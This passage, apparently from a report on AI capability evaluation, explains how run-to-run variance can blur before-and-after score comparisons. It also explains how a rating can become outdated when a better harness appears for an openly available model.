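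Testers have to allow for chance when they compare the old and new results. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54 per cent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same setup. Suppose a system succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks, and testers try it on 100 tasks before an update and 100 different ones afterwards. Even if the update changed nothing, the two scores could easily differ by up to 13 points. Using the same tasks both times and running each one more than once would make a real change easier to detect.

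A rating can also become out of date even if nobody changes the system. If someone releases a much better harness for an old model, the old result still describes the system the testers ran, but it is no longer a good guide to what people can do with that model. Anyone could build such a harness for an openly available model, so the developer may not know that the rating needs to be reviewed.
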